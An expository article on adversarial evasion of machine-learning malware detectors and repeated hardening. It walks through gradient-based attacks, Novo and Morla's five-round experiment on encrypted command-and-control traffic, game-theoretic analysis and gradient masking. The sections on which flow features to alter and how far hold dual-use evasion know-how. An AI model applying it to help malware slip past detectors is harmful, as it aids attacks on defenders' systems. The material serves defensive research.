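# Repeated attack and hardening between malware authors and detectors, when each side chooses its own round

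## Malware detectors, adversarial samples and the hardening loop

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal data or to give an outsider control of a computer. A malware detector is a program that labels a file, an app or a network connection as malicious or benign. For a long time detectors relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Malware authors get around signatures by encrypting or repackaging their files. Extracting signatures is also tedious, and the growing number of malicious files adds to the work. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, up from 21.6 million in 2018. Many detectors are therefore classifiers that learn from labelled examples of malicious and benign software, and can recognise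 malware that no analyst has examined.

An attacker can alter a malicious sample until a trained detector labels it benign. The defender can respond by retraining the detector on such samples, labelled as malicious, and the attacker can then attack the retrained detector. After a few rounds, the defender has several detectors and the attacker has several batches of altered samples. Each side has to choose among its own without seeing the other's choice, and the newest isn't obviously the right choice for either.

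### From a file to a label

Li and colleagues describe a detector as two functions and a threshold. The first function, feature extraction, turns a file into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The second turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the file is malicious. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector labels the file malicious. Training adjusts the detector's parameters to minimise its average loss on labelled examples. The loss grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

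Detectors use very different kinds of features. Drebin, a widely used Android detector, has thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages, whether its code reads the device's identifier, and whether a given web address appears in it. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes in the raw bytes of the file (up to about two million) and learns its own features during training. Both use static features, which a detector can extract without running the program. Dynamic features come from running the program and recording what it does. For a network flow, meaning one connection between two machines, typical features are the duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction, which remain visible when the content is encrypted.

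Two error rates describe how well a detector works. The miss rate is the share of malicious samples that it labels benign; papers also call this the "evasion rate" or "attack success rate" when an attacker has altered the samples. The false alarm rate is the share of benign samples that it labels malicious. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms, so a miss rate means little on its own. A detector that labels everything malicious has a miss rate of zero. Accuracy can mislead even more, because malware is usually the minority. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) test Android detectors on data that are about 10% malware, so a detector that labels every app benign would be about 90% accurate and miss all of the malware.

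### Adversarial samples

An adversarial sample is malware that someone has altered so that a detector labels it benign. The alteration happens after the detector has been trained. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, known as poisoning.

Li and colleagues list five things an attacker may have: the training data, the defence technique, the feature set, the learning algorithm with its parameters, and free access to the detector's outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all five. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, and in the strict version that McFadden and colleagues study, those outputs are labels without scores. A black-box attacker can still train a stand-in detector and attack it, hoping that the resulting samples also fool the real one. Defenders have full access to their own detectors, so McFadden and colleagues use white-box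 attacks to improve them.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the detector's parameters and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

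An invented detector for network flows uses two features, duration $x_1$ and packet count $x_2$, both scaled between 0 and 1. It computes $z = -4x_1 + 3x_2$ and converts $z$ to a probability that the flow is malicious with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A longer duration lowers this probability, and a higher packet count raises it. A malicious flow with $x = (0.3, 0.8)$ gets $z = 1.2$ and a probability of 0.77, so the detector catches it at a threshold of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is about $(0.93, -0.69)$, with signs $(+1, -1)$. Moving each feature by $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the direction of its sign gives $(0.5, 0.6)$. The detector now computes $z = -0.2$ and a probability of 0.45, so it labels the flow benign.

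The value of $z$ fell by 1.4, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights ($0.2 \times 7$). Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such attacks work so well mainly because this sum grows with the number of features. In a detector with a thousand features of the same average weight, a step of only 0.0004 per feature would lower $z$ by the same amount.

For a logistic detector like this one, the step is exactly the most damaging change within $\pm\varepsilon$ per feature, but for a neural network it is an approximation because the gradient can change direction along the way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a stronger version called projected gradient descent. This method takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and moves the result back into the permitted range whenever it leaves.

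### Altering a vector and altering a program

The example involves only a list of two numbers, but an attacker has to send a real connection or ship an app that runs. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out that changing numeric values is easy, but nobody can execute a feature vector, and the altered vector may not correspond to any working app.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the standard account of the gap. A feature-space attack alters the vector; a problem-space attack alters the program or flow itself. Going from an altered vector back to a program is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and for software it generally has no exact solution: many programs share one vector, and some vectors belong to no program. Pierazzi and colleagues also name four constraints on a realistic altered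 program:

- The attacker can only use changes that are actually available to them (often additions but not removals).
- The program must still do what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints tends to change features that the attacker did not intend to change, because new code brings its dependencies with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. An attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ actually gets $x + \delta + \eta$, and the extra term $\eta$ can raise or lower the score.

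In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker can hold a connection open longer but can't remove packets that the malware needs. Then only the first feature changes. The vector becomes $(0.5, 0.8)$, $z$ is 0.4, and the probability is 0.60, so the detector still catches the flow.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack under the corresponding feature constraints is necessary but not sufficient for a successful problem-space attack. A detector's miss rate on altered feature vectors is therefore best read as an upper limit on the miss rate that working malware could achieve, provided the search for alterations was thorough and excluded nothing a real attacker could do.

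### One round, and the rounds after it

Hardening is retraining a detector with adversarial samples that carry the correct label, malicious. One round consists of one attack on the current detector and one hardening:

1. The defender trains detector 0 on ordinary benign and malicious samples.
2. An attack on detector 0 alters the malicious samples. The output is a batch, samples 1. Some of the alterations usually fail to fool the detector, but they stay in the batch and count in the miss rate.
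3. The defender labels samples 1 as malicious and puts them in the training set.
4. The defender trains detector 1 on that set, then measures its miss rate on altered and unaltered malware and its false alarm rate on benign samples.

The next attack targets detector 1 and produces samples 2, which are included in the training data for detector 2. In general, detector $k$ is trained on samples $k$, and samples $k+1$ are made against detector $k$. (Samples 0 are the original malware.) The numbering is easy to confuse because samples 3, for example, are made against detector 2 but used to train detector 3.

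Step 3 does not specify what happens to material from earlier rounds. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo and Morla, 2020) gives three rules for reusing it. The sizes below assume 1,000 benign samples, 1,000 original malicious samples and 1,000 adversarial samples per round.

| Reuse rule | Training set of detector $k$ | Size at round 3 |
|---|---|---|
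| Replace | benign samples and samples $k$ | 2,000 |
| Keep latest | benign samples, original malware and samples $k$ | 3,000 |
| Keep all | benign samples, original malware and samples 1 to $k$ | 5,000 |

"Replace" removes all unaltered malware from the training set at the first hardening, and training then does nothing to preserve the detector's ability to catch it. "Keep latest" retains the unaltered malware but drops adversarial samples from earlier rounds, so the detector may lose the ability to catch those. "Keep all" retains both, but the defender has more data to train on each round. Under this policy, malicious samples outnumber benign ones by four to one at round 3, which may raise false alarms unless the defender reweights the data.

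### Hardening in rounds and the min-max objective

The term "adversarial training" covers two procedures that are worth keeping apart. Li and colleagues define it broadly, as minimising the loss on the original training data plus a weighted loss on some set of adversarial samples. "Keep latest" and "keep all" both fit that definition. Mądry and colleagues start from a stricter goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

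$S$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration with the highest loss for each sample. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these highest losses. In image recognition, $S$ usually permits a slight change to every pixel. For malware, McFadden and colleagues write the same objective with $S$ limited to changes that preserve the program's function.

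In practice, training toward this objective means attacking the current parameters at every small training step and updating them on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues also renewed their adversarial samples continually as the model changed. When hardening happens in separate rounds, the attack runs against a fixed detector, and the next detector then trains on a fixed batch of samples. This produces a series of detectors, each fitted to particular past batches, whereas min-max training produces a single detector.

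If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no allowed alteration fools the detector, including alterations nobody has tried. A low miss rate on samples $k$ doesn't imply a low miss rate on samples $k+1$. But the stronger assurance depends on choosing the right $S$ and on solving the inner maximum properly, which nobody can fully guarantee for a neural network. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works only as well as the defender can identify the most powerful attack.

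The two settings also differ in who moves last. In the min-max problem, the attacker's maximum is inside the detector's minimum, so the attacker responds to a detector whose parameters are already known. When each side picks from what it built in earlier rounds without seeing the other's pick, neither moves last, and the outcome depends on both picks.

### The cross-round table as a game

A cross-round table lists each detector's miss rate on each batch of samples, with detectors as rows and batches as columns. The numbers in this table are invented.

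| | Original malware | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 3% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Detector 1 | 4% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Detector 2 | 6% | 35% | 10% | 50% |

Each row shows one detector's miss rates across all the attacker's batches, and each column shows the miss rates for one batch across all detectors. Where the numbers match (detector 1 and samples 1, detector 2 and samples 2), the detector has trained on that batch, so the miss rate should be low. The next cell to the right is for the batch made against that detector, where a high miss rate is normal. Detector 2's 35% miss rate on samples 1 is a sign of forgetting, since detector 1 missed only 5% of the same batch. These interpretations assume that the malware in the table was kept out of training, because otherwise the low miss rates could reflect memorisation.

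The table can be treated as a zero-sum game, which Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe as a game where one player's loss is the other's gain. The attacker wants a high miss rate and the defender a low one. (This ignores false alarms and the attacker's costs, so it is a simplification.) A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice of the opponent. Take only detectors 1 and 2 and samples 2 and 3:

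| | Samples 2 | Samples 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Detector 2 | 10% | 50% |

If the defender runs detector 1, the attacker's best response is samples 2. The defender then does better with detector 2, which leads the attacker to prefer samples 3. The defender wants detector 1 again against samples 3, and the cycle repeats. Whatever pair they settle on, one side would gain by switching. Von Stengel's *Equilibrium Computation in Games* uses a two-by-two game with the same circular structure to show that there may be no stable way to play without randomness.

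A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities. Let the defender run detector 1 with probability 0.4 and detector 2 with probability 0.6. Samples 2 then get through with probability $0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 38\%$, and samples 3 with probability $0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 38\%$. The attacker gains nothing by preferring either. If the attacker in turn sends samples 2 with probability 0.3 and samples 3 with probability 0.7, the defender faces 38% with either detector. Each strategy is now a best response to the other, and such a pair is an equilibrium. (Adding back the rest of the larger table changes nothing here: detector 0 would do worse for the defender, and the original malware and samples 1 would do worse for the attacker.)

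John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) shows how to compute it with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The 38% is the value of the game, the result that each side can guarantee by choosing at random with the best probabilities. The defender could guarantee only 50% with a fixed choice, by always running detector 2, and the attacker only 20%, by always sending samples 3. The defender's guarantee holds even if the attacker learns the probabilities, as long as the attacker doesn't learn which detector was drawn.

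## An experiment in which attacker and defender pick their rounds separately

Novo and Morla measured a real cross-round table, unlike the invented one in the example above. They ran five rounds of attack and hardening on a detector for malware traffic, then tested every detector on every batch of samples, as if the two sides had stopped at different rounds. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for encrypted malware traffic.

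### The traffic, the detector and the attack

Malware on an infected machine usually exchanges command-and-control traffic with a server that its operator controls. When this traffic is encrypted, a defender can't search its content for known patterns. Blacklists of server addresses and certificates (the credentials a server presents when an encrypted connection opens) help only until the operator changes them. Novo and Morla's detector is meant to catch the traffic that blacklists miss, using only measurements of the connection itself.

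Novo and Morla collected 508 files of traffic recorded from 2016 to 2019 from a public website that documents malware infections. The files contained 20,747 encrypted flows. Novo and Morla labeled the 7,672 flows that matched a public certificate blacklist as malicious and treated the other 13,075 as benign. They drew 7,672 benign flows at random to balance the classes and set aside a random fifth of the data for testing. The test set therefore had roughly 1,530 malicious flows, so a miss rate of 0.1% in their results means one or two missed flows.

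Novo and Morla represent each flow as 86 features, such as its duration, packet and byte counts in each direction, round-trip times and connection options. They divide each feature by its largest value in the training set and take the square root, which puts the values between 0 and 1. The detector is a fully connected neural network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. It has three hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 units and over 2.8 million parameters. Before any attack, it missed 2.7% of malicious flows and raised false alarms on 7.3% of benign ones.

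The attack is the fast gradient sign method with a single step of 0.3, a big change for features that run from 0 to 1. Because of the square root, a flow that lasts 4% of the maximum duration has a value of 0.2, and raising that value to 0.5 increases the duration to 25% of the maximum, about six times as long.

The full attack changes all 86 features, up or down. Novo and Morla call it impracticable because they assume that the attacker won't rewrite the malware's main code and can only lengthen a connection or add traffic to it. So they also tried attacks that only increase certain features. The unhardened detector's miss rate was 95.0% under the full attack, 83.7% when the attack raised a "core" set of mostly packet and byte counts, 58.9% when it raised duration and the total packet and byte counts, and 35.5% when it raised duration alone. The miss rate for duration alone fell to 26.1%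 when they lengthened the recorded traffic itself instead of editing the feature vector. They think the delay also shifted other features, such as round-trip times, which would be an example of the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

Novo and Morla assume that both sides have the same public data and network structure. They allow for an attacker who has either stolen the detector or trained a stand-in. But they built only one series of detectors per reuse rule and attacked that series directly, so the attacker in effect has exact copies of all the defender's detectors.

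### Hardening against one set of changeable features

Before running several rounds, Novo and Morla hardened the detector once against each of 13 attacks, which differed mainly in the features they changed. They kept the original malware in the training set and tested each hardened detector on all 13 batches of altered malware, which they had made against the unhardened detector. The table gives the miss rates for five of the attacks, with the unhardened detector for comparison.

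| Detector hardened against | All features, up or down | Duration, up | Duration, packets and bytes, up | Core set, up | Core set, server side only, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 35.5% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| All features, up or down | 0.1% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Duration, up | 95.2% | 1.6% | 11.6% | 70.1% | 91.1% |
| Duration, packets and bytes, up | 94.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 96.9% |
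| Core set, up | 87.2% | 28.5% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Core set, server side only, up | 96.3% | 22.5% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 0.2% |

Across all 13 attacks, the miss rate never exceeds 1.6% when a detector faces the attack it trained on. It goes as high as 98.8% on other attacks.

The detector in the second row, hardened against changes to all features, mostly fails to handle changes to a few of them. It misses 36.1% of the flows with a longer duration, about the same as with no hardening, and does worse than the unhardened detector on the server-side attack. This is surprising because these narrower attacks stay within the same limit of 0.3 per feature, so a detector that had learned to resist every alteration within that limit would have caught them too. More likely, it learned to recognise flows in which every feature has changed at once.

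Training on narrower attacks doesn't help against the all-feature attack either. The 12 detectors hardened on other batches miss between 78.7% and 96.3% of all-feature samples. Hardening against one attack can help against similar ones. For example, the detector hardened on duration, packets and bytes also catches most flows in which only the duration was increased. Hardening did little harm to the detection of unmodified malware, of which no detector missed more than 6%. The hard part for the defender is guessing which features the attacker will change, and a wrong guess can be worse than not hardening.

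### Five rounds under three reuse rules

In the rounds experiment, Novo and Morla used the all-feature attack throughout and ran the loop once under each of the three reuse rules. These are the miss rates under "keep latest". Bold marks the direct attacks, which are samples made against the detector in that row.

| Keep latest | Original malware | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 3 | Samples 4 | Samples 5 |
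|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 2.7% | **95.0%** | 92.1% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Detector 1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | **90.2%** | 2.9% | 0.1% | 32.5% |
| Detector 2 | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | **59.7%** | 0.1% | 78.6% |
| Detector 3 | 2.9% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | **8.9%** | 32.1% |
| Detector 4 | 4.2% | 25.4% | 59.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | **32.9%** |
| Detector 5 | 8.0% | 18.4% | 55.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

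The next table gives the miss rates under "keep all". The batches from samples 2 onwards differ from those above because they target different detectors.

| Keep all | Original malware | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 3 | Samples 4 | Samples 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 2.7% | **95.0%** | 99.5% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Detector 1 | 3.3% | 0.2% | **99.5%** | 59.5% | 95.4% | 27.9% |
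| Detector 2 | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | **14.3%** | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| Detector 3 | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | **0.5%** | 0.2% |
| Detector 4 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | **3.0%** |
| Detector 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Under "Replace", which drops the original malware from the first hardening onwards, detector 1 misses only 5.7% of unmodified malware, but detectors 2 to 5 miss 99.8% to 100% of it. An attacker who knew that the defender used this rule could send the malware unmodified. The five direct attacks also stay strong, each with a miss rate above 91%.

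"Keep latest" avoids that failure because the original malware stays in every training set. Detectors instead forget the old adversarial samples, after a delay of one round. Detector 3's training set contained samples 3 but not samples 2, yet it misses only 0.1% of samples 2, compared with 85.4% of samples 1. Detector 4 likewise still catches samples 3 but misses 59.8% of samples 2. In every row, the detector still recognises the batch just before its latest one. (Novo and Morla write that detectors resist the next batch instead, but the table shows high miss rates on that batch in most rounds.) "Replace" has the same delay, which explains how detector 1 could still recognise malware that was no longer in its training set. Perhaps each detector started from the parameters of the one before it, so some of the earlier training survived a round. Novo and Morla do not report whether they did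 this or trained each detector from scratch.

The forgetting isn't permanent either. Misses on samples 1 rise to 85.4% with detector 3, then drop to 25.4% with detector 4 and 18.4% with detector 5, although samples 1 never returned to the training set. Samples 4 and 5 must resemble samples 1 in some way that helps detection, which hints at the cycling that game theory predicts.

With "keep all", detectors 3 to 5 miss almost no altered flows. Only these detectors fit Novo and Morla's description of the rule as robust at any iteration. Detector 1 misses 99.5% of samples 2 and 95.4% of samples 4, and detector 2 misses 14.3% of samples 3. Against detectors 3, 4 and 5, the attacker's most successful option in the table is unmodified malware, with miss rates of 8.3%, 3.1% and 4.9%.

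### A level playing field

Novo and Morla call a table a "level playing field" when no detector is best against every batch and no batch is best against every detector. Neither side can then win just by going through more rounds than the other, because the best round for each side depends on where the opponent stopped.

The "keep latest" table fits this description. A defender who always runs the newest detector misses 55.3% of malicious flows if the attacker sends sample batch 2. An attacker who always sends the newest batch gets 78.6% of its flows past detector 2 but 0.2% past detector 5. Each detector lets through more than half of the flows in at least one batch, but the defender can stop nearly all of any batch by choosing the right detector.

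The design nearly guarantees the second of those facts, though. Each batch has a detector that trained on it, so at least one detector was bound to do well on each batch unless the training had failed. No detector does well on all the batches, which is the more informative result.

Under "keep all", guessing the attacker's round could gain the defender very little. No single detector has the lowest miss rate in every column, but always running detector 4 keeps misses to 3.1% or less. Whether the choice of round mattered therefore depended on the reuse rule. A level playing field means only that no fixed choice is safe, and the odds need not be even. How much each side can guarantee by choosing at random is a separate calculation.

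### How far one run can be trusted

Each rule had one run of five rounds. Detector 1 has the same training data under "keep latest" and "keep all", so its two versions give some idea of the noise. They miss 5.1% and 3.3% of unmodified malware, and 90.2% and 99.5% of the samples made against them. Differences of two to nine points can therefore come from the randomness of training, but the jump from 0.1% to 85.4% on samples 1 is far too big for that. Because every batch depends on the detector before it, small differences can grow along the series, and in a second run the high miss rates might well appear in other cells. The broad contrast between the rules seems more trustworthy than the result for any particular pairing of detector and batch.

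The same noise matters for the assumption that the two sides share everything. Even with the same data and network structure, a real attacker would have to run a separate series and would end up with somewhat different detectors and samples. The defender's detector 3 would then have trained on the defender's own samples 3, not the attacker's. The miss rates on the diagonal might no longer be near zero in that case, but Novo and Morla did not test this.

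The paper also doesn't report false alarms for the five rounds. By round 5, the "keep all" training set has six malicious flows for every benign one, unless the defender reweights them. This imbalance could bias a detector towards the label "malicious", so that it misses less malware of every kind but raises more false alarms. The late detectors miss slightly more unmodified malware than detector 0 did, which is evidence against a general bias. But they could still be biased only on unusual-looking flows, some of which would be benign.

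The balanced classes also make the detector look more usable than it would be. If one flow in a thousand were malicious, detector 0's error rates would give the defender about 75 false alarms for each malicious flow caught. Novo and Morla acknowledge that real traffic is much less balanced and leave the matter to later work. Their benign flows are the ones in the same malware recordings that the blacklist didn't match, so some may be unrecognised command-and-control traffic. Two malware families, TrickBot and PandaZeuS, make up 86% of the malicious class. The random split puts both in the training and the test data, so the experiment has little bearing on new malware.

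The choice of attack probably matters most. All five rounds use the version that Novo and Morla consider impracticable, so their batches may consist largely of flows that nobody could send. Novo and Morla did not repeat the loop with attacks that only increase a few features. Those attacks start with a lower success rate, and the earlier results give little reason to assume that hardening against them would proceed the same way.

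### Robust detectors or a weak attack

Under "keep all", detectors 0 to 4 have miss rates of 95.0%, 99.5%, 14.3%, 0.5% and 3.0% against direct attacks. The low rates for the late detectors mean either that few alterations of up to 0.3 per feature still fool them, or that many do but a single gradient step no longer finds them.

The tables already show that the one-step attack falls short of the best possible attack. An attacker can leave a flow unchanged, and detector 3 misses 8.3% of unmodified malware, so the best possible attack on it would get at least 8.3% of flows through. The one-step attack got 0.5% through, which means that on average it made the malware easier to catch. The gap is clearer for detector 3 under "keep latest". The direct attack had a miss rate of 8.9%, while samples 1, which also stay within 0.3 of the original flows, reached 85.4%, so the attack failed to find many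 alterations that would have worked.

There were signs of this weakness even before hardening. When the attack could change duration, packets and bytes in either direction, the unhardened detector had a miss rate of 65.0%. When Novo and Morla limited the attack to the server side, the miss rate rose to 73.5%. Extra options can't lower the miss rate if the attack makes the best use of them, so the attack with more options was not doing so.

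*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs for this situation, known as gradient masking. A masked detector can still be fooled, but its gradient is a poor guide to the alterations that would fool it. One sign is that samples made without access to the detector work better than a direct attack. Samples 1 against detector 3 under "keep latest" fit that sign closely, since they were made against a different detector.

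Researchers studying image classifiers had encountered the problem before Novo and Morla's experiment. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, hardened a large classifier with one-step samples. At the largest change they tested, its accuracy on such samples rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but its accuracy against a multi-step attack was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the unhardened classifier. They also found that a classifier trained on fast-gradient-sign samples could become more accurate on altered images than on clean ones, because the alteration is so predictable that the network learns to infer the correct label from it. They called this label leaking. According to *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), it can happen even when the attack doesn't use the true label.

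Novo and Morla's hardened detectors have the same oddity. Under "keep all", detectors 3 to 5 miss at most 0.1% of the batches they trained on, but 3.1% to 8.3% of unmodified malware. Malware hardening may even make label leaking easier, because the defender alters only malicious samples, so any trace of alteration reveals the label. About half of the 86 features normally take a narrow range of values, so a shift of 0.3 in those should be obvious. This would also explain why the detector hardened on all features did so badly when only some of them changed.

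Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step hardening goes wrong. A flexible network can lower its training loss on one-step samples either by becoming resistant to all small alterations or by developing a loss surface that curves so sharply around each training example that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Their hardened image classifier made errors on 26.6% of one-step samples aimed at it directly and on 36.3% of samples made against another, unhardened network. When they took a small random step before the gradient step, the error rate was 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two ordinary gradient steps. A random first step was therefore more effective than one that followed the gradient at the image itself.

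Tramèr and colleagues repeated this on handwritten digits with a step of 0.3. One of their networks was fully connected, like Novo and Morla's detector. It stayed close to linear, and they judged it less prone to masking than the others. But adding a random first step to the attack raised the hardened network's error rate from 25.5% to 47.5%. Without hardening, the same change made little difference (92.4% and 95.4%). The network resembles Novo and Morla's detector only loosely, but the result suggests that a fully connected detector wouldn't be immune to masking.

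Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one-step hardening can work if the training attack starts from a random point within the permitted range. For a few years before that, one-step hardening had looked unworkable. They trained classifiers on small photographs and tested them with a 50-step attack. Starting the training attack from the unaltered image gave 0.00% accuracy, and starting from a random point gave 44.01%. Multi-step training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%. Their explanation is that a one-step attack from the unaltered image changes each feature by the full step or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. Novo and Morla's attack also takes one step from the unaltered input.

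Even with a random start, Wong and colleagues got 0.00% again when they used a larger step. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to zero. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy against the one-step attack rising rapidly at the same time. A test with the same one-step attack therefore can't distinguish a robust detector from a collapsed one. Novo and Morla ran no other kind of direct attack on their hardened detectors.

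Later work has explained more of the collapse but has not eliminated it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few one-step samples begin to lower the loss instead of raising it. The drop from 8.3% to 0.5% with detector 3 looks similar, although miss rates are a cruder measure than loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. In this account, the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still treats the collapse as a central obstacle for fast methods and multi-step training as the standard.

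All this may not apply to separate rounds. The image classifiers trained on samples that changed with their parameters, so a network could lower its loss by weakening the attack. In Novo and Morla's loop, detector 3 trains on batches that are already fixed. Distorting its gradient would therefore not lower its loss, and any masking would be a by-product of training.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed this kind of separation as a remedy. Their ensemble training adds samples made against other, fixed networks to the training set, and "keep all" does much the same with samples made against earlier detectors. On one image classifier, ensemble training lowered the worst error rate on transferred samples (those made against a different network) from 40.8% to 34.0%, and it reduced the masking. Direct attacks with several steps or a random start succeeded about as often as before. Cascade training resembles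 the rounds more closely. It attacks a first network with a multi-step method and adds the results to the training set of a second. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 15%.

The near-zero misses under "keep all" probably arose partly because late detectors became better at catching samples made against earlier ones, as ensemble training would lead one to expect. They also include the failure of the direct attacks, which is much weaker evidence of improvement. The obvious next test would be a multi-step attack from several random starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that such attacks beat one-step attacks and that larger permitted changes raise the success rate. Novo and Morla list other attack methods as future work. Detector 5, the most thoroughly hardened, was never attacked directly, even with the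 one-step attack, because the experiment ended before anyone made samples 6.

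## The view that keeping every round's samples exhausts the attacker

In Novo and Morla's experiment, the late "keep all" detectors missed almost none of the altered flows. On one view, this is to be expected, because an attacker can make only a limited set of changes that leave the malware working. Each round exposes some of the changes that fool the current detector, and a defender who keeps every sample permanently blocks them. Eventually the attacker runs out of changes, and the defender can run the newest detector without guessing which round's samples will arrive.

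The attacker can't literally run out of samples. If an attacker can add any combination of 50 optional features to an app, that app has $2^{50}$ versions, or about $10^{15}$, which is too many for any training set to hold. The detector has to learn from the few versions in its training set how to catch the rest. The best evidence that detectors can do this comes from loops in which the attacker stops finding samples that evade the detector after a handful of rounds.

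### Hardening trees by adding attacks as they grow

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gave an early example. A decision tree tests single features in sequence and outputs a number, and a tree ensemble adds the outputs of many trees. Boosting builds the ensemble one tree at a time, training each one to correct the errors of the earlier trees.

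Kantchelian and colleagues wrote two attacks on such ensembles. The exact attack translates the trees into an integer program and finds the smallest change that flips the label. They prove that deciding whether any input gets a given label is NP-complete, so the exact attack can take impractically long. The other attack is faster and changes the most useful feature, then the next, until the label flips.

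They used the fast attack for hardening, on 11,876 images of handwritten twos and sixes with 784 pixels each. Before adding each tree, they attacked every training image, changing at most 28 pixels, and fitted the new tree to the originals plus the altered images. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at once. The data followed "keep latest", but the earlier trees stayed in the ensemble, so the detector still included trees fitted to old attacks.

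The hardened ensemble made slightly fewer errors on unaltered images than the unhardened one (0.20% against 0.25%). It also appeared to be the most robust of the eight models compared, measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change, though this was not certain because the exact attack was still searching after a day. But by three other measures, such as the total amount of change, it was easier to fool than the unhardened ensemble.

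Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) later removed the batches in *TREANT*. Their method minimises a loss that accounts for possible attacks at each step of building a tree. They report ensembles that are "nearly insensitive to evasion attacks" on three public datasets.

### What the retraining guarantee covers

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, gave the loop a stopping rule and proved what follows when it stops. Their loop keeps every round's samples and ends when an attack on the malicious training samples produces nothing new.

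Let $O(\theta, x)$ be the altered sample that the attacker makes from malware $x$ against a detector with parameters $\theta$. The defender would like to minimise the adversarial loss

$$L_A(\theta) = \sum_{\text{benign } x} \ell(\theta, x) \;+\; \sum_{\text{malicious } x} \ell\big(\theta, O(\theta, x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one correctly labelled sample. (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also add a penalty on large parameters, which changes nothing in the argument.) This is hard to minimise directly because the altered samples change whenever $\theta$ does. The loop instead minimises an ordinary training loss over the accumulated data:

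$$L_N(\theta) = \sum_{\text{benign } x} \ell(\theta, x) \;+\; \sum_{\text{malicious } x} \; \sum_{x' \in \{x\} \cup N_x} \ell(\theta, x'),$$

where $N_x$ holds every altered version of $x$ from every round. Once the loop has stopped, the attacker's answer to the final detector is already in $N_x$ for each $x$. Its loss is therefore one of the terms in $L_N$, and no loss is negative, so

$$L_A(\theta) \le L_N(\theta).$$

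Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's proposition bounds the lowest adversarial loss that any detector could achieve. The inequality above, a step in the proof, is more useful to a defender because it concerns the detector that the loop produced. If that detector labels its whole accumulated training set correctly, the attack does not get any of the training malware past it.

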